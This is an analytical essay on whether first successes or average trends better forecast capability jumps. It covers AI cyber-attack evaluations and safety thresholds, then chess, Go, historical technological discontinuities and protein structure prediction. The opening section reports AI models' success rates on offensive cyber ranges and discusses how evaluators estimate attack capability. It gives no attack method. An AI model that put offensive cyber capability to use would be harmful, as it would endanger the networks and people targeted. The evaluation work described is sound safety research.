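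Other tests did show that GPT-5.6 Sol had some of the relevant abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares it with GPT-6 Astra on two sets of difficult tasks. The first has 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weakness, and the second has ten long attack scenarios.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
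|---|---|---|
| Real systems, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much more capable at long attacks than its score of zero on Zero Energy suggested. But its averages did not show how large the next improvement would be, because averages and completions both jumped with GPT-6 Astra. That model also solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. This first solve gave no advance notice of the rise in the average from 27% to 59%, because both came with the same model.

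Success on Zero Energy rose more sharply than the average on either of Irregular's two tests. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the log-odds of success on those tests rose by about 1.3. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts at Zero Energy, the log-odds there probably rose by at least 2.4. A single cyber range can go from unsolved to routinely solved between two releases while the score on a broad benchmark only doubles.

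Irregular's results also show that predicted difficulty can be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on challenges labelled Hard than on those labelled Easy. Its first success on a Hard challenge was therefore not proof of a new level of ability, because the label did not match what the model found difficult.

### What the time-horizon trend showed

AISI's time horizons can be used to check whether an average provided the same warning for the spring of 2026. They work like METR's, but require success 80% of the time within 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

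Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. At a doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight hours would take about 23 months. About half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat overstates how far Mythos Preview exceeded the trend, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model on cyber tasks at the time and six tasks are a small sample.

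The average had thus pointed to faster progress two months before the first completion of The Last Ones, though it did not predict the size of the jump. The same model then broke the trend and achieved the first completion, so neither event preceded the other. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A forecaster who saw the completion in April had no better way to tell.

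By then models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the average could barely measure further improvement, and without the token limit AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon at all. Models still had room to improve on the ranges. The usual argument for tracking first solves is that an average stays at zero on tasks that are too hard, but here first solves were useful because the average was approaching 100%.

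### Why safety evaluators count a single success

A model must succeed regularly to be useful for ordinary work, but an attacker can often discard the failed attempts. At Mythos Preview's April success rate of three in ten, ten attempts on The Last Ones would give a 97% chance of at least one success. A safety evaluator may therefore treat a capability as present well before it is reliable by the usual standard.

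That calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. This is true on The Last Ones, where setting off an alarm brings no penalty, but a failed attack on a monitored network may lead the defenders to shut the attacker out. The success rate per attempt matters more there, and a single success in ten attempts is less alarming than it looks.

OpenAI's safety rules also define danger by what a model can do, without setting a minimum success rate. Its "Critical" cyber threshold covers a model that can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not require a full demonstration of this capability before saying, while Astra was still in development, that the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out this level. By 10 August 2026, OpenAI had delayed the model's release, according to Axios'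 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

That decision came almost four months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, which the institute said supported the Critical rating. OpenAI's announcement gave outsiders a much earlier warning than the first completion of the range did, but they could not have produced that warning themselves because it depended on private testing.

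Whether to act on weak evidence depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a dangerous capability costs M and responding to a false alarm costs F. If p is the probability that the danger is real, responding is worthwhile when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should respond once p exceeds about 5%. At that threshold, a first solve can justify a response even if first solves usually lead to nothing. The same evidence would be too weak for an investor or a research planner whose threshold is 50% because a false alarm is about as bad for them as a miss.

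False alarms in cyber security do harm because defenders use the same skills as attackers. Axios reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models as companies tried to prevent misuse. OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Further testing does far less harm than withholding a model from everyone, so a single success can justify more tests, but delaying a release requires stronger evidence.

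The consequences of a missed warning may be impossible to undo once a similarly capable open model is free to download. AISI estimated in July that the best open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap gives defenders some time after a closed model first completes a test, even if that model completes it reliably from the start. AISI cautioned, however, that it was not predicting whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After Zero Energy, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

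### Estimating success on tasks never yet solved

The first model to complete a task may already be able to do so reliably, so evaluators need a way to estimate the success rate before they have seen a success. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models they tested, but reported early warning signs.

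Their milestone method divides a task into stages. The evaluators start the model at each stage with the earlier ones completed correctly, measure how often it completes that stage, and multiply the success rates. If a model completes each of four stages 20% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A hundred attempts at the full task would most likely all fail, but 25 attempts at each stage would produce about five successes per stage. Unlike the calculation from average steps on The Last Ones, this method tests the later stages directly, even if the model never reaches them on its own.

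In the other method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes several actions at each step and an expert chooses the best. Researchers then lower the estimate to account for this help. For example, if the expert chooses one action out of ten, researchers treat the model as having only a one-in-ten chance of choosing it alone.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that both gave less variable estimates than running the whole task and counting successes, but that both were biased. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on all the tasks, and by more, which the researchers attributed to how the method adjusts for the expert's choices.

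Simple examples show how such errors can arise. Suppose that a model starts with a hopeless plan in half of its runs and passes each of the four stages 40% of the time in the other half. Its average rate at each stage is 20%, so the milestone estimate is 0.16%, but it completes the full task in 1.3% of runs, which is eight times as often. A model can also find a route that skips the chosen milestones. With expert best-of-N, suppose that five of the ten actions proposed at each step would have worked equally well. Over five steps, the method gives an estimate of 0.001%, but the model alone would have succeeded about 3% of the time.

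For a safety trigger, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a capability look further away than it is. Evaluators using these methods should therefore treat a low estimate as weak reassurance. Højmark and colleagues recommended that later work draw on the large statistical literature on estimating rare events by sampling.

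## Chess and Go: first wins against long records of playing strength

Researchers have tested AI on cyber ranges for only a few years, but chess programs have about seven decades of estimated ratings. Leading Go programs have played recorded handicap games against strong humans since the late 1980s. These histories let us compare famous first wins with a long record of average strength.

### How a rating gap becomes a chance of winning

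The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) gives the same rule as a ratio: for every 400 points of difference, the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. A program with a rating of 2,400 should therefore score 1/11, or 9%, against a champion with a rating of 2,800.

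Even a much weaker program will probably win a game if it plays enough of them. The table assumes that no games are drawn and the program gains 50 points a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found roughly that pace for chess programs over four decades.

| Program's rating deficit | Expected score | Chance of a win in ten games | Years until the ratings are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
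| 100 | 36% | 99% | 2 |
| 200 | 24% | 94% | 4 |
| 400 | 9% | 61% | 8 |
| 600 | 3% | 27% | 12 |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 16 |

Draws delay first wins in chess. If a program rated 400 points below its opponent gets half of its expected score from draws, its chance of winning at least one of ten games is 37%, compared with 61% if there were no draws. Go games almost never end in a draw, because the second player usually receives compensation that includes half a point.

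A gain of 50 Elo points a year is a gain of 0.29 a year in log-odds, about an eighth of the 2.3 a year estimated from METR's data for recent AI agents. For the same number of attempts, going from a first win to an even score should therefore take about eight times as long in chess.

Elo works like the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. A program's rating already includes its first win, as well as all the losses that news reports leave out. A first win is most useful when a program has played too few games against strong opponents to have a reliable rating.

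### The chess milestones beside the rating trend

Estimates of early chess ratings are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a rating of about 800 for a 1957 program by Alex Bernstein. That figure comes from a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2,000. A straight line through these two estimates rises about 52 points a year and can be extended for comparison with later milestones.

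| Milestone | Year | Rating on the line | Opponent's rating or threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tournament win over a person (Mac Hack VI) | 1967 | 1,320 | about 1,500 | −180 |
| First master-level program (Belle) | 1983 | 2,160 | 2,200 | −40 |
| First tournament win over a grandmaster (Deep Thought) | 1988 | 2,420 | at least about 2,500 | −80 or more |
| First game won against the world champion (Deep Blue) | 1996 | 2,830 | about 2,800 | +30 |
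| First match won against the world champion (Deep Blue) | 1997 | 2,890 | about 2,800 | +90 |

Programs first beat a person, and later a grandmaster, slightly before the trend line for programs' playing strength reached the opponent's level. The Elo formula predicts wins before that point, and they probably did not come earlier because programs played few serious games against strong people. *Chess and Computers* reports that a program first played in a human tournament in 1967, the year of the first win.

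Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, but the next year it lost both games of a match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the first game, then lost three and drew two, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). IBM upgraded the machine heavily, and in May 1997 it won a rematch by 3½ points to 2½.

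Deep Blue therefore went from its first win to a score of at least half in 15 months. In rating terms, it performed 120 points below Kasparov in the first match and 58 points above him in the second. That is a gain of about 180 points, whereas the trend would have added about 65. But each match had only six games, so the standard error of the difference is about 155 points. The results fit either a large improvement or ordinary progress with some luck.

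AI Impacts points out that winning the match did not prove Deep Blue was the stronger player. If two fifths of games end in draws, a player 100 rating points weaker wins a six-game match about 11% of the time.

### Forecasting the 1997 match

A forecaster could have used either the rating line or one of the earlier milestones to estimate when a machine would equal Kasparov.

| Basis for the forecast | Available in | Forecast date |
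|---|---|---|
| Line through the 1957 and 1980 ratings | 1980 | 1995 |
| Win over Larsen, treated as equality with a 2,500 player, plus 50 points a year | 1988 | 1994 |
| Rating of 2,000 in 1980, plus 40 points a year | 1994 | 2000 |
| Deep Blue's score of two points out of six, plus 50 points a year | 1996 | mid-1998 |

All four dates fall within about three years of the match. The figure of 40 points a year comes from a 1994 article by L. Stephen Coles, which Grace cites. The rating line forecast the result better overall, because it was off by only two years and was available 17 years in advance. The two forecasts from milestones also need the trend, since getting a date from a win over a grandmaster requires assuming a rate of improvement. The 1996 forecast uses Deep Blue's whole score, including its three losses, because knowing only that it had won a game would not have been enough.

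This comparison benefits from hindsight, because a different set of ratings gives a much worse forecast. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. According to Grace, its top rating rose smoothly by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the list, passing Kasparov's best rating of 2,851 for the first time. Subtracting 50 points a year from that gives a rating of about 2,450 for the best program on ordinary hardware in 1997, 350 points behind Kasparov.

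On this estimate, Deep Blue was about eight years ahead of ordinary chess computers. IBM had built special chess chips for it, so a forecaster who followed the Swedish list would have expected a computer to beat Kasparov much later than one did. The two rating scales may also differ, since the Swedish ratings come from games between programs and Kasparov's came from games between people.

The Swedish list gave a better forecast for commercial programs. Three matches between such programs and top players in 2002 and 2003 were drawn, and the programs won decisively in 2005 and 2006. In the last major match, in 2006, Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. A program with Rybka's rating would have been expected to score about 70% against Kramnik, close to Deep Fritz's 67%. Programs on ordinary computers came to dominate the best human players about a decade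 after Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov.

No jump in chess ratings followed the 1997 match. AI Impacts gives a top Swedish rating of 3,558 in July 2020, so programs gained about 47 points a year after 2006, nearly the same pace as before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the largest jump above trend in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018 was worth about four years of normal progress. It came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger version of Rybka took the lead. Grace notes that the average program gained 120 points at that time, which suggests that the hardware accounted for much of the rise.

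### Shrinking handicaps in Go

In Go, a weaker player can receive a handicap of extra stones at the start of the game. Amateur ranks improve from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone. A program can win its first game at nine stones, then at seven and then at four, so the handicap measures partial progress towards winning an even game.

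The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players at decreasing handicaps. Grace found that the programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three. The rules exaggerated this unevenness because the handicaps fell in steps of two stones.

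computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts such results to a common scale. It treats a professional 1-dan as an amateur 6⅓-dan, adds a third of a stone for each further professional grade, and values a handicap of n stones at n − ½. The last column below applies that conversion to find the program strength at which each game would be even.

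| Date | Program that won | Opponent | Handicap | Strength for an even game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk (two games of three) | Trainees, about amateur 6-dan | 11 stones | about 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, professional 8-dan | 9 stones | about 1 kyu |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, professional 9-dan | 7 stones | 2.5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, professional 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
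| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, professional 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2-dan | none | 6.7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9-dan | none | 9 dan |

Grace puts the improvement of Go programs over three decades at about one stone a year. At that pace, a program that could win with four stones in March 2012 would have reached an even game with a 9-dan professional in September 2015. Counting from the March 2013 win instead gives September 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in March 2016, halfway between those dates.

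The close match is partly due to luck. Takemiya and Ishida were both in their sixties when they lost, so they were probably weaker than their 9-dan titles suggest. If each was one stone weaker than Lee, the forecast dates move a year later. The table also lists only wins, and one win in a handicap game doesn't show that the program would win half the time. The hardware varied even more than the opponents, from two processor cores at a 2014 event to more than a thousand processors for AlphaGo in 2015, according to computer-go.info.

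The last two rows look much more like a jump. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were about 2⅓ stones apart on this scale, a gap that would take more than two years to close at the usual pace, but AlphaGo beat them five months apart. It already beat Fan reliably, winning all five formal games and three of the five informal ones, which had less time per move. As with the Zero Energy cyber range, the public saw no stage at which the system could win only occasionally.

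### What experts expected from AlphaGo

DeepMind did not announce the October win until 27 January 2016, about six weeks before the match with Lee. Fortune (2016) reported the same day that Lee would be the next opponent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell was impressed but wasn't sure what to make of a win over the European champion, because the strongest players were mostly in Asia.

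Expert forecasts had differed widely before the announcement. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had expected superhuman Go to take about another decade. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, collected several more optimistic views. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said about a year before the announcement that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in about four years, which was off by one year.

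The win over Fan drew attention to AlphaGo, but after the announcement Brundage based his forecast of the match with Lee on how the program's strength increased with computing power. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's Elo rating with different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs) at two seconds a move. Brundage extended that relationship to the equivalent of five minutes a move, closer to the match conditions, and got a rating of around 3,500, about the same as Lee's. The day before the match began, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" because DeepMind was also improving the program.

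### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 1,080 points. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, still says the win over Lee came a decade before many experts thought it possible.

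Brundage argued that much of the jump came from spending more on hardware and staff. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most earlier Go programs. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest version tested used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and Brundage estimated that it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, if at all. More hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000.

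Grace's report found that older Go programs had also gained around 100 points with each doubling of computing power, with smaller gains at higher levels. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so a forecaster who knew DeepMind's budget could have expected a gain of up to 800 points from hardware alone. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing used in the largest AI training runs rose about tenfold a year, mainly because developers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

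Brundage thought AlphaGo was probably somewhat better than earlier programs even at equal computing power, but the published data didn't show by how much. AlphaGo also used neural networks, which had begun to improve other Go programs before DeepMind's announcement. Two researchers at Facebook had raised their program by two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on a popular Go server in January 2016. These ratings were public, so they gave some warning of faster progress even to people who didn't know about the win over Fan.

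Progress in Go looks slow over decades, but AlphaGo improved extremely fast over months. Grace (2020) calculates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play. In October 2017, however, DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May. Chess programs would take about seven years to match that five-month gain of about 360 Elo points.

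The self-play result also answers Brundage's suspicion that AlphaGo might depend on its large collection of human games. He had said that success without them would be more impressive. A real jump therefore followed the win over Fan, although its size depends on what AlphaGo is compared with. AlphaGo was far ahead of what small teams with ordinary computers had achieved, as Deep Blue had been in chess, but less far ahead of what a large company could have expected to buy.

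### Jumps in other technologies

Chess and Go are only two histories, and both are famous because the programs eventually won. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in a much wider range of technologies. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media and offering a reward. They chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

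The size of a jump was the number of years of earlier progress it equalled, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. A jump was "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

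AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. It reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, of which 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but about 14% of all progress.

Because of how the researchers chose the trends, 32% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports that 12 of 50 technologies showed big jumps in a separate count. If a closer investigation confirmed a third of them as large and robust, the rate would be 8%. Neither count is much evidence about AI. AI Impacts did not examine Go, and it found no jump of ten years or more in the only two AI trends it did examine, chess ratings and image recognition.

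*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, so readers can check whether a first success came before each jump.

| How the jump happened | Events |
|---|---|
| An earlier success of the same kind came first | Second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866), a high-temperature superconductor (1987) |
| The first success was itself the jump | First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858), first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), nuclear weapons (1945), intercontinental missiles (1957) |
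| A much larger version of something that already existed | Pyramid of Djoser, the ship Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge, the long-range Paris Gun |

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance but only when very cold, are the best example of a useful early success. In 1986 researchers found one in an unexpected class of ceramic materials. It worked at a temperature only about 26 years ahead of the trend, but theory had seemed to rule out superconductors much above that temperature. The next year, a related material produced a jump of 140 years relative to the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable gave a longer warning. It worked for about a month in 1858, eight years before the next working cable.

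For the four firsts that were themselves jumps, any warning had to come from something other than the first success. A missile that crosses the Atlantic without power for most of its flight must travel much faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted a large jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons once rockets had enough range. Aircraft had also been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to compete with ships. In both cases, steady progress on one component of the task gave an earlier signal than the first success.

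Early successes were often followed by faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern had clear exceptions. The Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

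Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that major technologies are usually almost useless in their first version but often improve quickly afterwards. This supports watching first successes even when they are unimpressive. The first laser, in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Over the next 15 years or more, the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every six months, compared with about every ten years between 1800 and 1945.

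But Korzekwa also found that progress had usually sped up before the major advance, so people might have been able to predict the advance from the earlier trend alone. He had not tested these patterns rigorously, and estimated a 50% chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong. He chose his examples from AI Impacts' list of possible jumps, and most are technologies that became important. A prototype that worked once and led to nothing would rarely appear on such a list, so we can't tell from these examples how often a first success is followed by a major advance.

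## Protein structure prediction: first accurate models against average accuracy

The record of protein structure prediction includes early successes that didn't lead to further progress, which lists of famous technologies leave out. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Measuring that shape in a laboratory is laborious and expensive, so researchers have long tried to calculate it from the order of the residues. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which records the targets, entrants and scores.

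### How the contest measures accuracy

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, or have solved but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. Entrants see only the amino acid sequence and usually have three weeks to submit up to five models per target (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors, who don't know which group made which model, then compare the models with the laboratory structure. CASP keeps a record of entrants' failures as well as their successes.

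The main score is GDT_TS, or GDT for short. A program lays the model over the real structure and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues (2005), in *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments*, give the score as the average of the four percentages:

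GDT = (N₁ + N₂ + N₄ + N₈)/4

For example, a model with 20% of its residues within 1 ångström, 45% within 2, 75% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 60. A random model typically scores between 20 and 30 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). A model that scores above about 50 usually has the right overall fold, and one that scores above about 90 matches the laboratory structure as closely as experimental error allows. In 2005 the organisers wrote that the task would be complete when almost all models scored above 90, however difficult the target.

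GDT gives partial credit, so what counts as a first solve depends on the score threshold chosen. CASP's published trends usually use the best model that any group submitted for each target, so they are closer to the share of targets solved by at least one group than to the average score of a single system.

A target is much easier to model if a laboratory has already solved the structure of a related protein, because entrants can use that structure as a template. In both of the first solves below, the Baker group at the University of Washington modelled the target without a template.

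### The 2004 model and the decade after it

In 2004 the group predicted the structure of a small protein, T0281, with a typical error of 1.5 ångströms. The University of Washington's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* calls this the first blind prediction from sequence alone to come close to atomic accuracy. In the 2020 contest, an error of that size corresponded to a GDT of about 90.

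The organisers called T0281 particularly noteworthy in 2005, but their measures for targets of this kind showed almost no general progress. They counted a model as good if more than 40 of its residues were within 4 ångströms of their true positions. The best models met that standard for 15 of 23 targets (65%) in 2002 and 17 of 25 (68%) in 2004.

Progress on targets without templates then remained slow for about ten years. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2016), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, describe this part of the field as "largely stuck for the last decade". Anyone who took T0281 as a sign of a jump within ten years would have been wrong.

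The main obstacle was the size of the search. The group's program, Rosetta, tried many possible shapes and looked for the one with the lowest energy, since proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. If each residue could take only three positions, every extra residue would triple the number of shapes, and a program that tried them all would need a thousand times more computing power to handle about six more residues. Real programs search far more efficiently by moving toward lower-energy shapes, but they can get stuck in shapes that are only the best among similar ones. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that physics-based methods had some impressive successes on small targets but did not scale to larger ones.

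In 2005 modellers reported that they often generated accurate models of small proteins but couldn't tell them apart from less accurate ones.

### The 2014 model and the method behind it

The Baker group's next major first came in 2014 with T0806, a protein of 256 residues. The group's model scored 60.55, and the next best group's scored 34.38, according to *Evaluation of free modeling targets in CASP11 and ROLL* (Kinch, Li and colleagues, 2016). The model had the right overall fold but got some details wrong. For example, *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* notes that it showed mostly helices in a region where the protein has two flat strands.

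The 2014 model of T0806, with a typical error of 3.6 ångströms, was much less accurate than the 2004 model of T0281. It still turned out to be the better sign of later progress, though a forecaster who ranked the two by accuracy would have taken the 2004 model more seriously.

The group still used Rosetta for T0806 but added information from evolution. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. For example, if a small residue becomes large, its neighbour may have to become smaller to make room. Researchers can compare the same protein across many species, look for pairs of positions that tend to change together, and infer that they touch. Each correct contact rules out a huge number of possible shapes.

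Researchers had known about this idea since around 1994, but typically more than 80% of the contacts they predicted were wrong. Moult and colleagues trace much of the failure to a statistical mistake. If residue A touches B, and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together even if they are far apart. Newer methods separated direct links from indirect ones by analysing all the pairs at once.

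*Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* (Ovchinnikov, Kinch and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Baker group combined these contacts with Rosetta. Without the contacts, separate runs of the program did not converge on a common shape. But the contacts alone weren't enough. The group's automatic server, which lacked a new step for recombining and improving the best models, had an error of 11.6 ångströms.

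### Why the second success spread

The 2014 method needed proteins with many known relatives, and T0806 was one of the few targets that year with enough of them. This limit was already easing because genome projects, run for other purposes, were adding sequences quickly. By December 2015 the public databases held 55 million protein sequences but only 106,000 structures. Each newly sequenced genome could add relatives to many protein families at once, whereas the 2004 method needed more computing for larger proteins.

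Less than a year after the contest, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested the method on other proteins, starting with 13 membrane proteins whose structures laboratories had recently solved. For 11 of them, the runs converged on a shape, and the parts of the model that converged were within about 4 ångströms of the real structure. The researchers then applied the method to 121 large protein families with no known structure and obtained models for 58. They couldn't check these against real structures, but convergence between runs gave them some idea of which models to trust.

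Other groups soon adopted the new methods for predicting contacts. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, report that in 2016 the best models scored above 50 on half of the 32 template-free targets with more than 100 residues. Entrants had almost never achieved that before. If success means getting the fold of a large protein right, the lead time from T0806 to success on half of such targets was about two years. These were the best models from all groups, so no single group was necessarily that reliable.

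Researchers had published versions of the method from 2011 onwards, and several benchmark studies before the 2014 success had suggested that it could predict contacts accurately when a protein had enough relatives. Someone who followed those studies could have expected a success like T0806.

### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

Google DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. The system used a deep neural network to estimate the probability of each possible distance between two residues, rather than only predicting whether they touched. It then adjusted the protein's shape to fit those estimates. In earlier rounds, the trend line for the best models' accuracy fell steeply as targets became harder, but in 2018 it stayed above 60 on the 100-point GDT_TS scale even for the hardest targets.

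The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed that year, first reacted in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13: "What just happened?"* In a later version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), he called the result an "anomalous leap" and calculated that progress had been about twice as fast as in the previous few contests. AlphaFold's lead over the second-best group was also unusually large. But he pointed out that AlphaFold built on a decade of academic work on related sequences and neural networks, and that the rest of the field had improved too.

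AlQuraishi also thought that if the faster trend continued, predicted structures might reach an average GDT of about 85 in roughly five years. That would arguably solve the problem of finding a protein's overall fold, though not of finding every detail that matters for designing drugs.

AlphaFold 2 reached about that level on the hardest targets at the next contest, in 2020. Scores for the best models, almost all from AlphaFold 2, trended from about 95 on the easiest targets to 85 on the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 targets scored above 90, so the median was also above 90. Among the targets with no detectable relative of known structure, about 30% scored above 90 and 75% at least 80, so their median was between 80 and 90. Some of the remaining error probably came from the laboratory structures, since many of the hardest targets had lower-quality experimental data.

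The jump came mainly from one system, AlphaFold 2. Other groups produced a better model on only four targets. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2's total score, based on how far its models exceeded the average entry, was two to three times the runner-up's. The rest of the field had also advanced. Automatic servers, none of which ran AlphaFold 2, did about as well in 2020 as the best groups had in 2018.

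### Which result gave the better warning

The table shows what a forecaster could have seen at each contest. Contact precision is the share of correct predictions among a group's most confident predictions of contacts between residues far apart along the chain.

| Contest | Best contact precision | Best models without a template |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about 20% | One near-atomic model of a small protein, little general progress |
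| 2014 | 27% | Correct fold for a protein of 256 residues |
| 2016 | 47% | Above 50 on half of the targets with more than 100 residues |
| 2018 | 70% | Above 60 even on the hardest targets |
| 2020 | No further improvement | About 85 on the hardest targets |

The accurate model of T0806 came six years before AlphaFold 2, but it supported only a narrower forecast, that researchers would be able to find the folds of large proteins with many known relatives. By 2018 that forecast had come true. Every template-free target with at least as many sufficiently different relatives as residues scored above 50.

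AlphaFold 2's accuracy on the hardest CASP targets no longer depended on how many related sequences were known. In DeepMind's own tests on a larger set of proteins, accuracy was lower for some with fewer than about 30 related sequences, but many models of such proteins were still very accurate. The T0806 result did not imply that the need for many related sequences would largely disappear.

The 2016 and 2018 averages gave less advance warning than the 2014 success but a better idea of the pace. AlQuraishi based his forecast on the trend in average accuracy, and the date he predicted was about three years too late. That is a large error for a five-year forecast, but he correctly expected the averages to keep rising quickly, and the field did reach the level he named. He could not have estimated either the level or the date from the 2014 success alone.

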